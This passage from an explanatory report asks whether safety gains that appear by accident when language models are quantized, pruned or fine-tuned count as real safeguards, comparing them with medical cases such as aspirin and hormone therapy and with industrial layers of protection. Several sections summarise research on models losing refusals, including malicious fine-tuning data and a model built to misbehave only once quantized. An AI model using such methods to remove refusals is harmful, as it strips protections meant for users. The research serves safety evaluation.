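| RMU | 6.7% | 8.3% | 64.9% | 12.4% | 96.3% | 94.0% |

SimNPO, which treats the unwanted answers as bad examples, moved the weights two to four times as far as the other methods, which fits its smaller recovery at 4 bits. Pruning worked differently. It removed the smallest weights, where unlearning had made a disproportionate share of its largest changes. This is one person's work on one model, but the 8-bit and 4-bit results agree with the 2024 paper.

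An accidental gain that rests on small changes to many weights could disappear when those weights are rounded. A gain from pruning is a little different because pruned weights normally stay at zero when rounded, but rounding still changes the other weights. More pruning can also remove the gain, as it did at 30% sparsity in Hasan and colleagues' study.

An attacker can also prepare a model that seems harmless at full precision and misbehaves only once quantized, as *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) describes.

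### Further training

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a particular job, can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it to. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on a common set of instructions and measured how often it responded harmfully to harmful requests. The rate was 3.1% when the training data was clean and 40.4% when 5% of the examples were malicious, while accuracy on a broad knowledge test hardly changed (48.4% and 48.0%). A company that trains on its customers' data may not notice a few malicious examples.

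*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports a small accidental safety gain that disappeared with further training. Models trained on their own answers became safer after one pass through the data, but with enough training they ended up slightly less safe than at the start. A lab that tested only after the first pass would have recorded a gain that the finished model did not have.

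### Sampling and serving settings

As in defensive distillation, a language model's temperature divides its raw scores before they become probabilities. At temperature 0, the model always picks the highest-scoring word, and at higher temperatures it draws a word at random according to those probabilities.

Suppose the logit for "Sure" is 0.1 higher than the logit for "Sorry" at the start of a reply, and compression reverses the order, so "Sorry" leads by 0.1. At temperature 0, the model switches from always complying to always refusing. At temperature 1, the chance of a refusal rises only from 47.5% to 52.5%. A test at temperature 0 can therefore make a tiny change look like a complete fix on a borderline request.

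In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine models at three levels of precision (16-bit, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ) and six temperatures from 0 to 1. A panel of six models judged about 322,000 responses from 161 of the 162 combinations of model, precision and temperature.

Attack success stayed the same or fell at 4 bits in seven of the nine models. The clearest loss was in SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety to begin with. Its attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. These results are more reassuring than Kadadekar's, in which three of five AWQ versions lost many refusals while keeping their quality. The two studies used different models and tests, so a laboratory can't assume that either result applies to its own model.

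Temperature mattered more for consistency. In vulnerable models at temperature 1, Prasad and Pal's measure of how often the decision to refuse or comply flipped reached 53%, even where average attack success changed only modestly. Quantization and temperature did not systematically worsen each other's effects. On an index where positive values mean the combined damage exceeds the sum of the separate effects, results ranged from −0.195 to +0.045.

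Other studies found mixed effects of temperature. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, models based on Llama were always more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, while models based on Mistral showed no clear difference. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, sampling at temperature 0.6 changed the share of lost refusals by less than 5 points. That fits the example above, because a borderline request may be either refused or answered, and the effects largely cancel out over many prompts. Large losses of safety therefore tend to appear at any temperature, while small gains are harder to establish.

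A higher temperature can also create an accidental safety gain. *The Instability of Safety* reports that models complied with harmful requests least often at temperature 1, in 3.0% of cases, but suggests this may be because their answers became less coherent. Verdicts also flipped more often at temperature 1 than at temperature 0.

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) offers a partial explanation for the flips. On 91 harmful prompts that a model refused at temperature 0, only 57% of samples at temperature 2, which is far above normal use, began with the same four tokens as the original refusal. In the other samples, internal signals associated with refusal were weaker, even when the reply still began with a known refusal phrase.

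Developers often leave sampling settings unchanged when they compress a model. *TempQuant* (2026) notes that Qwen recommends a temperature of 0.6 for both the full-precision Qwen3 and its own 4-bit releases. It also reports that outside developers copy this setting for versions with as few as 3 bits. But quantization changes the probabilities that temperature adjusts, so the same setting may produce different behaviour.

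The people who run a model can remove refusals without changing its weights, by compressing its KV cache. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* reports that Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals under a compressed cache, while its perplexity rose by only 3%. A much larger model, with 72 billion weights, was also vulnerable. It refused 222 of 320 harmful requests with a 4-bit cache, but only 28 with a 2-bit cache.

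### Compression with safety as a target

If ordinary compression treats safety as a side effect, developers can instead make it part of the goal. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, compare the compressed model with two others, the finished chatbot and the raw model from which its developers trained it. Their method minimises

loss = (distance from the chatbot) − 0.75 × (distance from the raw model)

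The method measures the second distance only on the 500 words whose probabilities differ most between the two reference models. Instruction and safety training changed these words' probabilities most, so the method concentrates on preserving that change. It needs no examples of harmful requests. The table gives accuracy on SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge, with both weights and activations at 4 bits.

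| Model | Uncompressed | Best ordinary method | Safety-aware method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

The method recovered about half of Llama 3.1's loss but only a tenth of Qwen2's. The smaller gains may be noise. When Wee and colleagues varied the number of words in the comparison, Llama 3.1's score moved unevenly, from 58.4 with 10 words to 57.4 with 50 and 60.1 with 500. They also appear to have chosen the best settings on the benchmark they used to report the result, which would exaggerate the gain. They have not yet tested the method with other calibration texts or with formats that compress only the weights.

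Q-realign is meant to restore refusals that a model has lost through fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, Tan and colleagues train a simple classifier in each layer to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by the model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, they quantize the model to 8 bits and adjust the rounding so that activity on harmless requests stays as it was and activity on harmful requests looks clearly harmful to the classifier. The penalty for a harmful request is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), where *s* is the classifier's score, so it falls from 3.05 when *s* is −3 to 0.05 when *s* is 3.

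The effects are much larger than Wee's. For Llama 2 with 5% malicious training data, the rate of harmful responses fell from 40.4% to 7.9%, and accuracy fell by less than one point. With 10% malicious data, the rate fell from 67.1% to 4.0% for Gemma 2 9B and from 60.4% to 5.8% for Qwen2.5 7B. Rounding alone probably isn't the cause, since 8-bit quantization had little effect on refusals in most earlier studies. The repair took about 40 minutes for a 7-billion-weight model on one consumer graphics card.

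The main experiments used a fixed set of harmful requests, with no adaptive attack and no count of refused harmless requests. A method that pushes harmful requests towards refusal could easily do the same to some harmless ones. The largest model had 9 billion weights. The experiments also don't show whether the repair would survive another round of fine-tuning or a move from 8 bits to 4.

Other methods repair the model after quantization. Le's *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* proposes moving the quantized weights back towards directions associated with safe behaviour. Wee and colleagues criticise *Q-resafe* (2025), which patches the finished model, for needing extra curated data. Safety-aware compression at least comes with a stated account of what it should preserve, so a later team knows what to test.

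### What to fix and what to retest

To keep an accidental gain, a laboratory has to treat the tested version as fixed. It should record the compression method and its settings, the calibration text, the file format, the program that runs the model, the cache precision, the temperature and the other sampling settings. "4-bit Llama" is too vague a description, as Kaya's table shows. The laboratory should repeat the safety test if it changes any of these items or the weights.

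The test needs to use the same prompts to compare the new version with both the uncompressed model and the version that had the gain. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) studied 50 quantized models in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* and found that up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed the same. A laboratory should therefore check which answers changed as well as how many.

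Some switching is normal, though. In Kaya's tests, an 8-bit version changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts without significantly changing the overall rate, so it can serve as a reference for how much switching to expect from a change with little overall effect.

Tracking a small safety gain across updates takes a large test. With 400 prompts, the 95% interval around Kaya's 10.3-point gain was about 4 points either way. To track a 2-point gain, a laboratory would need to narrow that to 1 point, which would take roughly 6,000 prompts if the verdicts varied as much. Most of the gains in the earlier count were below 5 points, so a laboratory that ran only a quick check after each update would often fail to notice that a gain had disappeared.

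A quick screen can help decide which versions need the full test first. Kadadekar scored each version by how much the openings and length of its refusals had changed. The score flagged all ten versions that had lost many refusals while keeping most of their quality, and put 23 of the 45 versions in a low-risk group. But Kadadekar tuned the score on those same versions, so a laboratory would have to recalibrate it for its own models. A low score is also no evidence that an accidental gain has survived, because the screen is designed to detect large losses.

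Finally, someone has to be responsible for the gain. The engineers who change a format or a cache setting are usually responsible for cost and speed, and their measurements would not show that refusals had fallen. That person needs to hear about such changes before release, run the comparison and have the authority to withdraw any safety credit if the gain has gone.

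## What happened to unplanned protective effects in medicine?

Some unplanned benefits of medicines have proved real, but usually for fewer people than the first reports suggested. Aspirin saves lives after a heart attack, but healthy older people gain little from it and bleed more. Diabetes drugs called SGLT2 inhibitors became a treatment for heart failure. Hormone therapy did not protect women's hearts in a large trial, and a tuberculosis vaccine did not prevent COVID-19. Researchers still don't know for certain whether a shingles vaccine prevents dementia.

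Researchers settled most of these cases with randomized trials. These trials assign people at random to the treatment or a comparison, often a placebo (a dummy treatment), so a large difference between the groups probably comes from the treatment. An observational study compares people who took a medicine with people who didn't, and the two groups may differ in other ways.

### Aspirin after a heart attack

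In 1956 L. L. Craven, an American family doctor, reported that about 8,000 people had taken aspirin daily on his advice, and that none of those who kept taking it had a detectable clot in the heart or brain in eight years. He had no comparison group and left out anyone who had stopped taking it. Laboratory work in the 1960s made a protective effect more plausible by showing that aspirin interferes with platelets, the blood cells that start clots.

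Stronger evidence came from a drug surveillance group in Boston that asked hospital patients which medicines they had taken, hoping to catch side effects early. *Regular Aspirin Intake and Acute Myocardial Infarction* (1974) compares 776 heart attack patients with 13,898 patients who had other illnesses. Regular aspirin use was less common among the heart attack patients.

The interviewers could only speak to people who had reached hospital and survived, so the finding had two possible explanations. Aspirin might have prevented heart attacks, or it might have made them deadlier, so that aspirin users died before anyone could interview them.

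A randomized trial of aspirin was already under way in Cardiff, with men who had recently left hospital after a heart attack. Peter Elwood, who led the trial, recalls in the James Lind Library's *The first randomized trial of aspirin for heart attack* that a member of the Boston group telephoned with the news early in 1972. The Cardiff team would have to stop the trial if aspirin was killing people, so they broke the code to see which men were taking it. Six men on aspirin had died, compared with eleven on placebo.

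Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time, so the figures proved no benefit. But they made a large harm unlikely, and the team expanded the trial. (The epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke, in the James Lind Library's *Aspirin an unanticipated beneficial effect*, writes that the team stopped early, which contradicts Elwood's own account.)

In the final count, 47 men on aspirin and 61 on placebo had died, out of 1,239 in the trial. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five. Elwood, Cochrane and colleagues (1974), in *A randomized controlled trial of acetyl salicyclic acid in the secondary prevention*, called their results inconclusive and asked for more trials. The *British Medical Journal* printed the Boston and Cardiff papers side by side under the heading "For debate". Elwood was annoyed at the time but later came to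 think the editor's caution was right.

By 1980 six trials had enrolled 10,859 heart attack patients, but none had by itself shown a significant fall in deaths, so researchers began to combine trials. An overview of ten trials of aspirin and similar drugs found 25% fewer heart attacks, strokes and vascular deaths among people who had already had a heart attack. In 1985, 11 years after the Boston report, the US Food and Drug Administration accepted that aspirin could make heart attacks less likely for some patients, according to *Aspirin and myocardial infarction*.

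The most convincing single trial, reported in *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988), gave 17,187 patients in 417 hospitals a month of low-dose aspirin or placebo, starting on the day of the heart attack. It also separately tested a clot-dissolving drug. Within five weeks, 9.4% of the aspirin group and 11.8% of the placebo group had died of vascular causes, so aspirin prevented one death for about every 41 patients treated.

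The trial is also a famous example of how subgroup results can mislead. When the researchers divided patients by star sign, aspirin seemed slightly harmful for those born under Gemini or Libra and very beneficial for everyone else. Chance can hide a real benefit in a subgroup or produce a false one, so a claim that a treatment works differently between groups needs its own evidence.

### Aspirin in healthy people

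Aspirin prevents second heart attacks, but early trials disagreed on whether it also prevents first ones. *Randomised trial of prophylactic daily aspirin in British male doctors* (1988) followed 5,139 apparently healthy doctors for six years and found no significant difference in heart attacks or strokes between those assigned aspirin and the rest. An American trial stopped early because men on aspirin had 44% fewer heart attacks. However, *Aspirin Prophylaxis for the Primary Prevention of Myocardial Infarction* reported that aspirin had prevented fewer than two heart attacks per 1,000 people per year in that trial, and found too little evidence to recommend for or against routine use.

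*Aspirin in the primary and secondary prevention of vascular disease* (2009) combines six trials in mostly healthy people with 16 in people who already had vascular disease. The table adds ASPREE, a later trial of 19,114 older Australians and Americans without heart disease, dementia or physical disability. All figures are events per 10,000 people per year, though the 2009 analysis and ASPREE define those events slightly differently.

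| People | Vascular events without aspirin | With aspirin | Events prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already had vascular disease | 820 | 670 | 150 |
| Mostly healthy adults | 57 | 51 | 6 |
| Healthy older people (ASPREE) | 113 | 107 | 6 |

In the 2009 analysis, aspirin lowered the rate of vascular events by 18% in people with vascular disease and by 12% in healthy people. These reductions are similar, but people with vascular disease had 14 times as many events to prevent, so their absolute benefit was 25 times as large. Aspirin also caused about three extra major bleeds per 10,000 healthy people per year, half the number of vascular events it prevented in that group.

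For older people, the balance of benefit and harm was worse. *Effect of Aspirin on Cardiovascular Events and Bleeding in the Healthy Elderly* (McNeil, Wolfe and colleagues, 2018) reported 86 major bleeds per 10,000 people per year on aspirin and 62 on placebo. The 24 extra bleeds compare with six fewer vascular events, and that reduction could easily be due to chance. The main ASPREE paper, *Effect of Aspirin on Disability-free Survival in the Healthy Elderly* (McNeil, Woods and colleagues, 2018), found that aspirin did not help people live longer without dementia or disability. Deaths were slightly more common on aspirin, and NEJM Journal Watch attributes the whole difference to cancer.

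Some trialists call ASPREE's result on the heart "uninformative, not null" and think it had too much influence on guidelines, according to Florida Atlantic University's *Experts Challenge Aspirin Guidelines Based on Flawed Trial Reliance*. They have a point about vascular events, for which ASPREE's hazard ratio (the event rate on aspirin divided by the rate on placebo) was 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.83 to 1.08. That range includes both no effect and the 12% reduction found in 2009.

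But doctors also have to weigh the harms. In their reply, *From the ASPREE investigators*, McNeil, Tonkin and colleagues (2025) stress the extra bleeding and deaths and say they have not yet found a subgroup in which aspirin's benefits outweigh its risks. EMJ's *Aspirin Not Recommended for Primary Prevention in Older Adults* reports that longer follow-up still showed 24% more major bleeding among aspirin users.

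Other groups fell in between. The American College of Cardiology's *Aspirin in Reducing Events in the Elderly* (2018) summarises two trials from the same year. One found no benefit from aspirin in younger people at moderate risk. The other found that aspirin prevented vascular events in people with diabetes, but extra bleeding offset part of the gain.

Many people kept taking aspirin after the evidence no longer supported such wide use. In 2014, the FDA recommended against taking it to prevent a first heart attack, according to Popular Science's *Millions of Americans take aspirin to prevent heart disease*. In a 2019 US survey, 46% of people aged 70 or over without a history of cardiovascular disease still said they took it regularly, according to *Short- and long-term impact of aspirin cessation in older adults*. A negative trial may not be enough to make people give up a protection they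 have already adopted.

### Why a surprise can be easier to believe

A medicine's intended effect is hard to measure in observational studies because doctors give the medicine to people who are already at higher risk. People who take heart drugs usually have heart disease, so they have more heart attacks than people who don't take them, even if the drugs work.

Vandenbroucke argued in 2004 that unanticipated effects can escape this problem. If nobody knows that a drug affects a disease, nobody can consider the risk of that disease when deciding who gets the drug. The James Lind Library's *Reducing biases in judging unanticipated possible treatment effects* illustrates the argument with hormone therapy, which doctors began prescribing widely for menopausal symptoms in the 1960s. Few doctors or patients considered the risk of clots in the veins, so women who took hormones probably started with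 much the same risk as women who didn't. Observational studies correctly found more clots among users.

However, the argument applies only to differences that arise because someone had the effect in mind. Users may still differ by accident, for example because they are richer. The argument also stops working once the supposed benefit is widely known, because people then start choosing the medicine for it. Aspirin users in the Boston study had mostly taken it for other reasons, but a similar survey today would include many people who took it because they feared a heart attack.

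### Hormone therapy and the heart

The same hormones are medicine's best-known example of a benefit that turned out to be false. Women have few heart attacks before menopause and more afterwards, when their oestrogen levels have fallen. Oestrogen tablets also improve cholesterol levels. Many doctors therefore thought that replacing the hormone would protect the heart, and observational studies seemed to support this. In the Nurses' Health Study, which followed tens of thousands of American nurses, women taking oestrogen developed serious heart disease at a little over half the rate of women who had never taken it.

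The Women's Health Initiative then tested the idea in two randomized trials. The first gave 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 either placebo or oestrogen plus a second hormone, progestin. Its organisers stopped it in 2002, about three years early, because the harms outweighed the benefits. The second tested oestrogen alone in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy.

| Evidence | Rate of heart disease relative to women not assigned to or taking hormones | 95% interval |
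|---|---|---|
| Nurses' Health Study, 1991 | 0.56 | 0.40–0.80 |
| Randomized trial, oestrogen and progestin, 2002 | 1.29 | 1.02–1.63 |
| Randomized trial, oestrogen alone, 2004 | 0.91 | 0.75–1.12 |
| Nurses' Health Study, reanalysed like a trial, 2008 | 0.96 | 0.78–1.18 |

The 29% increase in the first trial meant about seven extra cases of heart disease per 10,000 women per year. The added risk to each woman was small, but millions were taking hormones, and many expected a large benefit.

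One explanation for the false benefit is that healthier women were more likely to take hormones. In an invented example, half of all women are well-off and have a 2% risk of heart disease, and the other half are poorer and have a 6% risk. Hormones have no effect, but 80% of well-off women and 20% of poorer women take them. Among 1,000 users, 800 are well-off and 200 are poorer, which gives 16 + 12 = 28 cases. Among 1,000 non-users, the proportions are reversed, which gives 4 + 48 = 52 cases. Users therefore have 0.54 times the heart disease rate of non-users.

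Researchers adjust for such differences, but only for those they have measured. The nurses were more alike in income and education than women in general, so wealth alone can't explain the result.

The other explanation is that many users in the Nurses' Health Study had already been taking hormones for years when a comparison began. If hormones cause some heart attacks soon after a woman starts taking them, the women harmed early are missing from the group of long-term users, and the remaining women look unusually healthy. The Boston aspirin researchers had to worry about a similar gap in their data.

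In 2008 Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the nurses' data as if they came from a trial. They compared women who had just started hormones with women who had not, and counted all outcomes from then on. Most of the apparent protection disappeared. In the first two years, the rate of heart disease was 1.42 times as high among the women who had started, although the confidence interval included no effect. Much of the original error therefore came from how researchers had analysed the data, and better methods could have revealed it before the trials.

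The dispute is now about timing. When the Women's Health Initiative researchers combined their two trials, the hazard ratio for heart disease was 0.76 for women within ten years of menopause, 1.10 for those 10 to 19 years past it and 1.28 for those 20 years or more past it. The trend fits the idea that oestrogen slows the early stages of artery disease but can do harm once the disease is advanced. But the confidence interval for the youngest group ran from 0.50 to 1.16, so the trials didn't establish a benefit even for them.

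A Danish trial of about 1,000 women who had recently reached menopause supports starting hormone therapy early. After ten years, 16 women on hormones had died or developed heart failure or a heart attack, compared with 33 untreated women. But the trial used no placebo and recorded only 49 cases. In 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against taking hormones to prevent chronic disease. In November 2025 the FDA said it would remove prominent warnings about heart disease and some other risks from the labels, and it emphasised the benefits of starting within ten years of menopause. Hormone therapy may still protect some women's hearts, but this claim is much narrower than the one doctors believed in the 1990s.

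### A tuberculosis vaccine against other infections

BCG is a century-old vaccine against tuberculosis. In poor countries with many infant deaths, vaccinated babies died less often than protection against tuberculosis alone could explain. Laboratory studies suggested a mechanism called trained immunity, in which the vaccine changes first-line immune cells so they respond more strongly to unrelated germs.

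In a trial in Uganda, the tuberculosis vaccine BCG reduced other infections during babies' first six weeks of life, while similar trials in Denmark and Australia found little effect. *Non-Specific Effects of Bacillus Calmette-Guérin* (Trunk, Davidović and Bohlius, 2023) combined 16 randomized trials with 34,197 participants of all ages. In trials with up to a year of follow-up, deaths from any cause were 21% lower among people given BCG. Adding one longer trial, which carried more than 40% of the weight, shrank the reduction to 12%, and it was no longer statistically significant.

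BCG also seemed to cut respiratory infections by 44%, but the results varied widely between trials, and smaller trials tended to show larger benefits. That pattern often appears when small trials with disappointing results go unpublished.

When COVID-19 arrived, the BCG vaccine was cheap, familiar and available, and countries that gave it to all babies seemed to have fewer cases. In a small non-randomized study in the United Arab Emirates, none of the 71 health workers who accepted a repeat dose reported COVID-19, compared with 18 of the 209 who declined. People who accept a vaccine may also be more careful in other ways, so this comparison had the same weakness as the hormone studies.

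The BRACE trial gave 3,988 health workers in five countries either the BCG vaccine or a saline placebo. *A Randomized Trial of BCG to Reduce COVID-19 in Healthcare Workers (BRACE)* (Pittet, Messina and colleagues, 2023) estimated that 14.7% of the BCG group and 12.3% of the placebo group had symptomatic COVID-19 within six months, a difference that could be due to chance. *BCG vaccination of healthcare workers for protection against COVID-19* (Messina, Pittet and colleagues, 2024) reported 22.6% and 19.6% after a year. That difference of 3.0 points was just statistically significant, with a confidence interval of 0.2 to 5.8 points. This result is weak evidence that BCG did harm but strong evidence against a large benefit in this group.

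Three of the BRACE researchers and a colleague responded that the details of a trial matter, after reviewing 11 trials in *Interpreting the Results of Trials of BCG Vaccination for Protection Against COVID-19* (Noble, Messina and colleagues, 2023). The trials used different strains of BCG and different definitions of COVID-19, in people of different ages. The best evidence for wider protection comes from newborns, whose immune systems are still developing, while most BRACE participants were adults under 60 who had already had BCG. BCG might also cause more mild illness while preventing severe illness, but the trials recorded too few hospital stays to tell.

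The one trial with strong evidence that the BCG vaccine protected against COVID-19 was unusual. It gave people with type 1 diabetes at least three doses of a Japanese strain, starting two or more years before the pandemic. One of 96 vaccinated people caught COVID-19, compared with 6 of 48 on placebo. There were only seven cases, so a few chance infections could have changed the result greatly.

The reply makes sense biologically, and it is a good reason not to extend the COVID-19 result to newborns. It is weaker as a defence of using BCG against COVID-19, because Noble and colleagues found no single factor that explained the mixed results. When trials differ in many ways, someone can easily find a difference that separates the successes from the failures. *Efficacy of BCG vaccination against COVID-19 in health care workers* (Xia, Meng and colleagues, 2025) later combined 12 trials with 18,086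 people, leaving out the diabetes trial because it gave repeated doses. The vaccinated groups' risk was 1.02 times that of the control groups, and neither strain, country nor length of follow-up explained the differences between trials.

### From side effect to approved use

SGLT2 inhibitors lower blood sugar by making the kidneys pass more of it into the urine. In 2008, after a scare about an older diabetes drug, the FDA began asking makers of new diabetes drugs to show that their products did not raise the risk of heart disease. The makers of empagliflozin, an SGLT2 inhibitor, therefore ran a trial of 7,020 people with both type 2 diabetes and vascular disease, mainly to rule out harm.

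The results, published in 2015, surprised most cardiologists. Over about three years, 2.7% of people on empagliflozin were hospitalized for heart failure, compared with 4.1% on placebo, and 3.7% died from cardiovascular causes, compared with 5.9% on placebo. Because the trial was randomized, differences between users and non-users could not explain the gain. However, the researchers had measured many outcomes, so one of them might still have improved by chance.

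Trials of two other drugs in the class soon showed similar drops in heart failure. Researchers then designed a trial to test dapagliflozin as a treatment for heart failure. The 4,744 participants had heart failure and a weakened heart, and more than half did not have diabetes. They received either dapagliflozin or placebo on top of their usual treatment. In the dapagliflozin group, 16.3% of patients had worsening heart failure or died of vascular causes, compared with 21.2% in the placebo group. The benefit was about the same with and without diabetes, so better control of blood sugar could not be the main reason.

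In May 2020 the FDA approved dapagliflozin for this kind of heart failure, less than five years after the first surprise. An approved use, or indication, specifies the disease and the patients for whom the regulator has judged that the benefits outweigh the risks. Doctors may prescribe a drug for other uses, but the company can't advertise it for those uses.

The usual route to a new indication therefore has several stages:

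1. Someone notices an effect, often in data collected for another purpose.
2. Researchers look for it in independent data and consider other explanations.
3. They run a randomized trial in the patients who would receive the treatment, having chosen the main outcome in advance.
4. A regulator reviews the benefits and harms and decides which claims the label may carry.
5. Doctors and companies keep watching for harms that the trial was too small or too short to find.

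Regulators sometimes accept an unplanned benefit without a new trial. In 2016 the FDA let the makers of empagliflozin claim that it reduced cardiovascular deaths in people with diabetes and cardiovascular disease, based on the original safety trial. Its advisers had voted 12 to 11 in favour. The claim covered only patients like those in that trial, and the heart failure claims came later, after dedicated trials.

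Nobody has fully explained how the drugs help the heart. Regulators acted without an explanation because trials had directly measured hospital stays and deaths. But without one, it is harder to predict who else will benefit. In a 2024 trial of 6,522 people who had just had a heart attack and were at risk of heart failure, 8.2% of those on empagliflozin and 9.1% of those on placebo died or were hospitalized for heart failure. The difference was not statistically significant, although these patients had seemed likely to benefit.

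### A shingles vaccine and dementia

The newest case, the shingles vaccine, is partway along that route. Shingles is a painful rash caused by the chickenpox virus, which stays in the nerves for life and can become active again. Several observational studies found less dementia among people who had received a shingles vaccine. But people who seek out vaccines tend to be healthier, and people in the early stages of dementia may be less likely to arrange one.

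Wales's shingles vaccination programme accidentally created something close to a randomized trial. When it began on 1 September 2013, people born on or after 2 September 1933 could get the vaccine, while those born earlier never could. About 47% of people born in the first week after the cutoff received it, compared with almost nobody born in the week before. People born a few days apart should otherwise have much the same risk of dementia, so a sharp difference in dementia rates at the cutoff probably comes from the vaccine.

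Eyting and colleagues reported the result in *Nature* in April 2025. Over seven years, eligibility for the vaccine lowered the share of people with a new dementia diagnosis by 1.3 percentage points. They estimated that the vaccine itself lowered the risk by about a fifth (interval 6.5% to 33.4%). The effect was much clearer in women than in men. An Australian study published the same month used a similar age limit and found a drop of 1.8 points over 7.4 years. Research in Ontario, published in 2026, used birth dates in the same way and also found less dementia among eligible people.

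This evidence is much better than the early evidence for hormone therapy. Vandenbroucke's argument applies, because the officials who chose the cut-off were thinking about shingles and cost. The birthday rule also removes the accidental differences between users and non-users that his argument does not rule out.

Even so, the intervals are wide, and doctors' records can miss dementia or show it late. The studies also tested an older vaccine, made from a live, weakened virus, that many countries have since replaced with one containing a single viral protein. A study of US health records found that people given the newer vaccine went longer without a dementia diagnosis than those given the older one, but that study had no birthday rule to make the groups comparable.

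Scientists don't yet know how the shingles vaccine might protect against dementia. It may prevent the virus from inflaming the nervous system, or it may alter immunity more broadly, as researchers proposed for BCG. The next step would be a large randomized trial with dementia as its main outcome. Older people who are due a shingles vaccine already have a good reason to get it, and any protection against dementia would be an added benefit.

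### Where the comparison with AI fails

A medical trial predicts the next patient's outcome better than a static test predicts the next attack on a model, because an attacker who learns how the model was compressed can change methods the same day. Bacteria can evolve resistance to a drug, but publishing the ISIS-2 trial did not change how aspirin affects arteries. Medicine is a better guide to model errors that nobody provokes, such as stereotyped answers or careless advice to ordinary users.

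Models are also much easier to test than drugs. ASPREE needed 19,114 volunteers and nearly five years, and no volunteer could take both aspirin and placebo over the same period. A laboratory can give the same prompts to a model before and after compression, repeat the test overnight and discard a bad version without hurting anyone. Doctors sometimes have to act on observational evidence because a trial would take a decade or be unethical, but laboratories rarely face those obstacles when testing a compressed model.

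Comparing the original and compressed models on the same prompts also avoids the problem that misled researchers about hormone therapy, which was that healthier women were more likely to choose it. Vandenbroucke's argument therefore adds little to a direct comparison. It becomes relevant again if a laboratory compares different models that their developers chose to compress or leave alone, or if it tries many compressed versions and keeps the one with the best safety score. In the second case, the laboratory is selecting for the gain, so the gain is no longer unexpected, and which version scores best depends partly on luck.

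In other ways, accidental benefits are easier to study in medicine than in compressed models. Aspirin is the same molecule today as it was in 1974, and human bodies are similar enough for a trial in one country to inform doctors in another. Two 4-bit versions of the same model can behave differently, and a laboratory may replace both within months. The BCG vaccine also varies, since it comes in several strains, and this has made its results harder to interpret than aspirin's.

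Medical trials can also count deaths, strokes and hospital stays, the harms patients want to avoid. Most AI safety tests count refusals or similar responses to prompts, so someone still has to argue that fewer bad responses will mean less harm. Cholesterol was a similarly indirect measure in the case for hormone therapy. The tablets improved cholesterol levels, but the women who took them in trials did not have fewer heart attacks.

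## What must a feature show before it counts as a safeguard?

In a chemical plant, a feature counts as a safeguard only if it stops a stated hazard, still works when the other protections fail, and can be checked by someone else. A feature that was not designed for safety can still qualify if engineers specify, test and maintain it. Most accidental safety gains from compression fall far short of this standard. Nobody has said what they protect against, and they usually alter a model's existing refusals instead of adding a second protection.

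### Layer of protection analysis

Chemical companies developed layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, in the 1990s to decide whether a plant has enough safeguards. A team takes one cause and one consequence at a time, such as a wrongly opened valve and an overflowing petrol tank. It estimates how often the cause occurs and multiplies that by the probability *p* that each layer of protection fails when needed:

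accidents per year = causes per year × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × …

In 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot near London overflowed and the vapour exploded. The tank's level gauge had stuck, and a separate high-level switch failed to stop the flow. The Process Safety Leadership Group, which brought UK regulators and fuel companies together, later wrote *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. In one of the report's examples, someone does a task every week and gets it wrong 1% of the time, which gives 52 × 0.01 = 0.52 errors a year.

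Suppose a plant has 0.52 errors a year, each of which would overfill a tank unless a safeguard prevented it. An alarm fails to prevent the overflow one time in 10, and an automatic shut-off fails one time in 100. The tank then overflows 0.52 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00052 times a year, or about once in 1,900 years. If the company tolerates one overflow in 1,000 years, the plant meets that limit. But if the alarm and the shut-off read the same gauge, a stuck gauge that disables the shut-off will probably keep the alarm silent too. If the alarm is not counted, the estimate is one overflow in about 190 years, and the plant misses the limit.

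AIChE's *LOPA*, an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, gives three conditions for a layer to count:

- **Effective.** The layer actually prevents the consequence when it works as designed.
- **Independent.** It shares nothing with the event that starts the accident or with the components of other layers.
- **Auditable.** Someone can check that it is there and works.

The Buncefield switch shows why the last condition matters. The switch was designed as a safeguard, but it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. Nobody had fitted one, so the switch did nothing on the night it was needed.

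An accidental gain does not easily meet the first condition, because nobody designed it to do anything. Under the fuel-storage guidance, engineers must define what an alarm has to achieve before they analyse how well it performs. It is "not enough simply to identify an instrument" and call it a layer of protection. A laboratory that notices a higher refusal rate can likewise write down which requests, from which attackers, the compressed model should resist, so that it has a claim a test can refute.

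A claim that a feature is a safeguard has to name the hazard because, as the consultancy Primatech points out, the same safeguard may qualify for one scenario and not for another. For example, a higher refusal rate may count as a safeguard against casual users but not against someone who optimizes a jailbreak.

### How much credit can ordinary equipment earn?

A plant's basic process control system exists to help make the product, but it also prevents many accidents by keeping temperatures, pressures and levels where the operators want them. This makes it the nearest industrial parallel to an efficiency technique that also improves safety.

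Under IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, engineers may not claim that a protection layer in the ordinary control system reduces risk by more than a factor of ten, however good its record. To claim more, they have to build and assess the function as a safety system.

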